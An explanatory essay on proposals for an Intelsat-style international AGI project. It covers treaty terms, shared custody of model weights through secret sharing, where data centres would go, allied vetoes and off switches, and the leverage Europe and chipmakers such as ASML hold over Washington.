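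The draft treaty is temporary, like Intelsat's first agreements. Members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

MacAskill describes the note as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. He doesn't plan to pursue this line of research further. He tentatively favours an international project but has become more hesitant, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment.

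A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that it might be impossible to stop the technology from spreading once several countries shared it, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. MacAskill lists weaker security as a drawback compared with a US-only project, and calls for very strong protection everywhere. Half of the computing power would be outside the US, so at least two countries would have to build and guard sites that nobody yet knows how to make secure.

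### A de facto world government

A more fundamental reason MacAskill and Hadshar want allies involved is that the first project to build AGI might end up governing the world without anyone having planned it, as Forethought argues in *AGI and World Government*. The project's leaders would decide what goals and rules the AI follows. If an intelligence explosion then gave them a large enough advantage, they could disarm other countries, stop rival projects and decide how much power to hand back. This scenario requires a fast, sustained and concentrated intelligence explosion, which MacAskill and Hadshar think nobody can rule out.

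A coalition would make such a government more likely in one respect. Rival countries might restrain a US-only project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment, but a coalition that contained the whole chip supply chain would be stronger and have fewer rivals. However, a coalition should be less likely than a US-only project to become a dictatorship, because the other members could resist if one government turned authoritarian.

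That protection depends less on the 52% vote the plan gives America than on whether the other founders could shut down the data centres. A vote is of little use against a government that has physical control of the AI and ignores the result.

MacAskill and Hadshar also want each country's share of the votes to be fixed. If votes followed population, a country could gain power after AGI by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. But fixed shares could become very disproportionate as populations changed. They want members to renegotiate the whole arrangement after a set number of years, because a good world government is very hard to design, and people should be able to do it better after more thought and with help from AGI.

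### What Europe and the chipmakers could demand

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Taiwan's TSMC uses them to make about 90% of the most advanced processors, and South Korean companies lead in the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. In a serious dispute with America, the Dutch government could in theory delay new machines or stop ASML from servicing the ones at TSMC.

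In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme scenario in which Europe uses access to ASML's chipmaking machines as leverage, and give several reasons why this would be hard to do. ASML relies on American technology, including a laser business in the United States, so Washington could retaliate against the company directly. Europe also depends on America for defence, cloud computing and energy. Using the machines as leverage against China would risk economic retaliation and could speed up China's efforts to make its own. European countries mainly set their own export controls, which makes a quick joint decision difficult.

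The allies' bargaining power could also disappear just when they needed it, as Britain's scientific lead did between 1941 and 1943. Machines already in factories would keep making chips for a while, and America has far more AI chips than any ally. Forethought notes that America might stop depending on its allies once it had enough chips to develop AGI. This is a good reason for them to negotiate early and together. MacAskill wants other democracies to form a bloc before they approach Washington, as the Europeans did over Intelsat.

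Europe's other asset is its market of about 440 million consumers. The European Union could make companies guarantee access to their best models as a condition of selling there, much as it made Switzerland accept free movement of people in return for partial access to the single market. American companies need revenue from foreign customers to fund ever larger training runs. Nationalising AI development would weaken Europe's position, because a secret government project with no customers wouldn't need that revenue.

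Being a US ally has not guaranteed access to American AI. Negele and colleagues point out that a Biden administration rule, since revoked, limited the number of advanced chips that 18 EU countries could buy. In June 2026, the Commerce Department briefly imposed a licensing order on Anthropic that covered every foreign person, including citizens of allied countries.

Europe would struggle to build its own alternative. In late 2025 it had about 5% of the world's AI computing power, and its best models were six to twelve months behind the leaders. Negele and colleagues want the president of the European Commission to order an AGI preparedness report, ideally within six months, on how Europe could benefit from AGI without losing its independence. They chose a report over immediate action because a large investment in the wrong thing could waste hundreds of billions of euros. However, six months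 would be a long delay if AGI arrives as early as they think it might.

### The research questions

| Question | Work so far | What nobody has settled |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | MacAskill would encrypt them and give each founder a part, with six of the nine needed to unlock them | How to protect the weights while the model is running |
| Where do the data centres go? | MacAskill would put half in America and half in other founding countries | Which other countries could secure and power them |
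| What may allies veto? | MacAskill has a list of major decisions, based on Intelsat's | Whether allies should be able to stop a training run |
| How can members enforce their commitments? | MacAskill proposes off switches and a ban on AI trade with countries outside the system | Whether anything would work against a member that already had superintelligence |

The first question has a partial mathematical solution. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret key into nine pieces so that any six are enough to recover it, but any five reveal nothing about it. The key is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each country receives a different point on the curve as its piece. Six points determine the curve, while five fit every possible key equally well.

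Encrypting the weights protects a model only while it is stored. Chips need the unencrypted weights to run the model, so once six founders had unlocked it in an American data centre, the US government could seize the building and copy the weights. Preventing this would require chips that stop working without the allies' continuing permission and that can withstand tampering by engineers with months to take them apart.

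Off switches have a similar weakness, because the country that controls the building could try to disconnect them. If any single founder could use the switch, one hacked or careless government could also stop the whole project. MacAskill mentions an alternative that the US might accept more readily, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. An ally could then withdraw its contribution but couldn't stop the US from continuing with the rest.

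Enforcement has received the least work. In 2025 MacAskill and Hadshar asked whether members could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive advantage, and the 2026 plan offers only precautions to take before one gains it. Forethought has stopped most of its research on the subject. A useful next step would be a crisis exercise with separate American, British, Dutch, South Korean and Japanese teams, in which America breaks the agreement shortly before reaching AGI. The organisers could see whether the allies agreed on a response while America still needed them.
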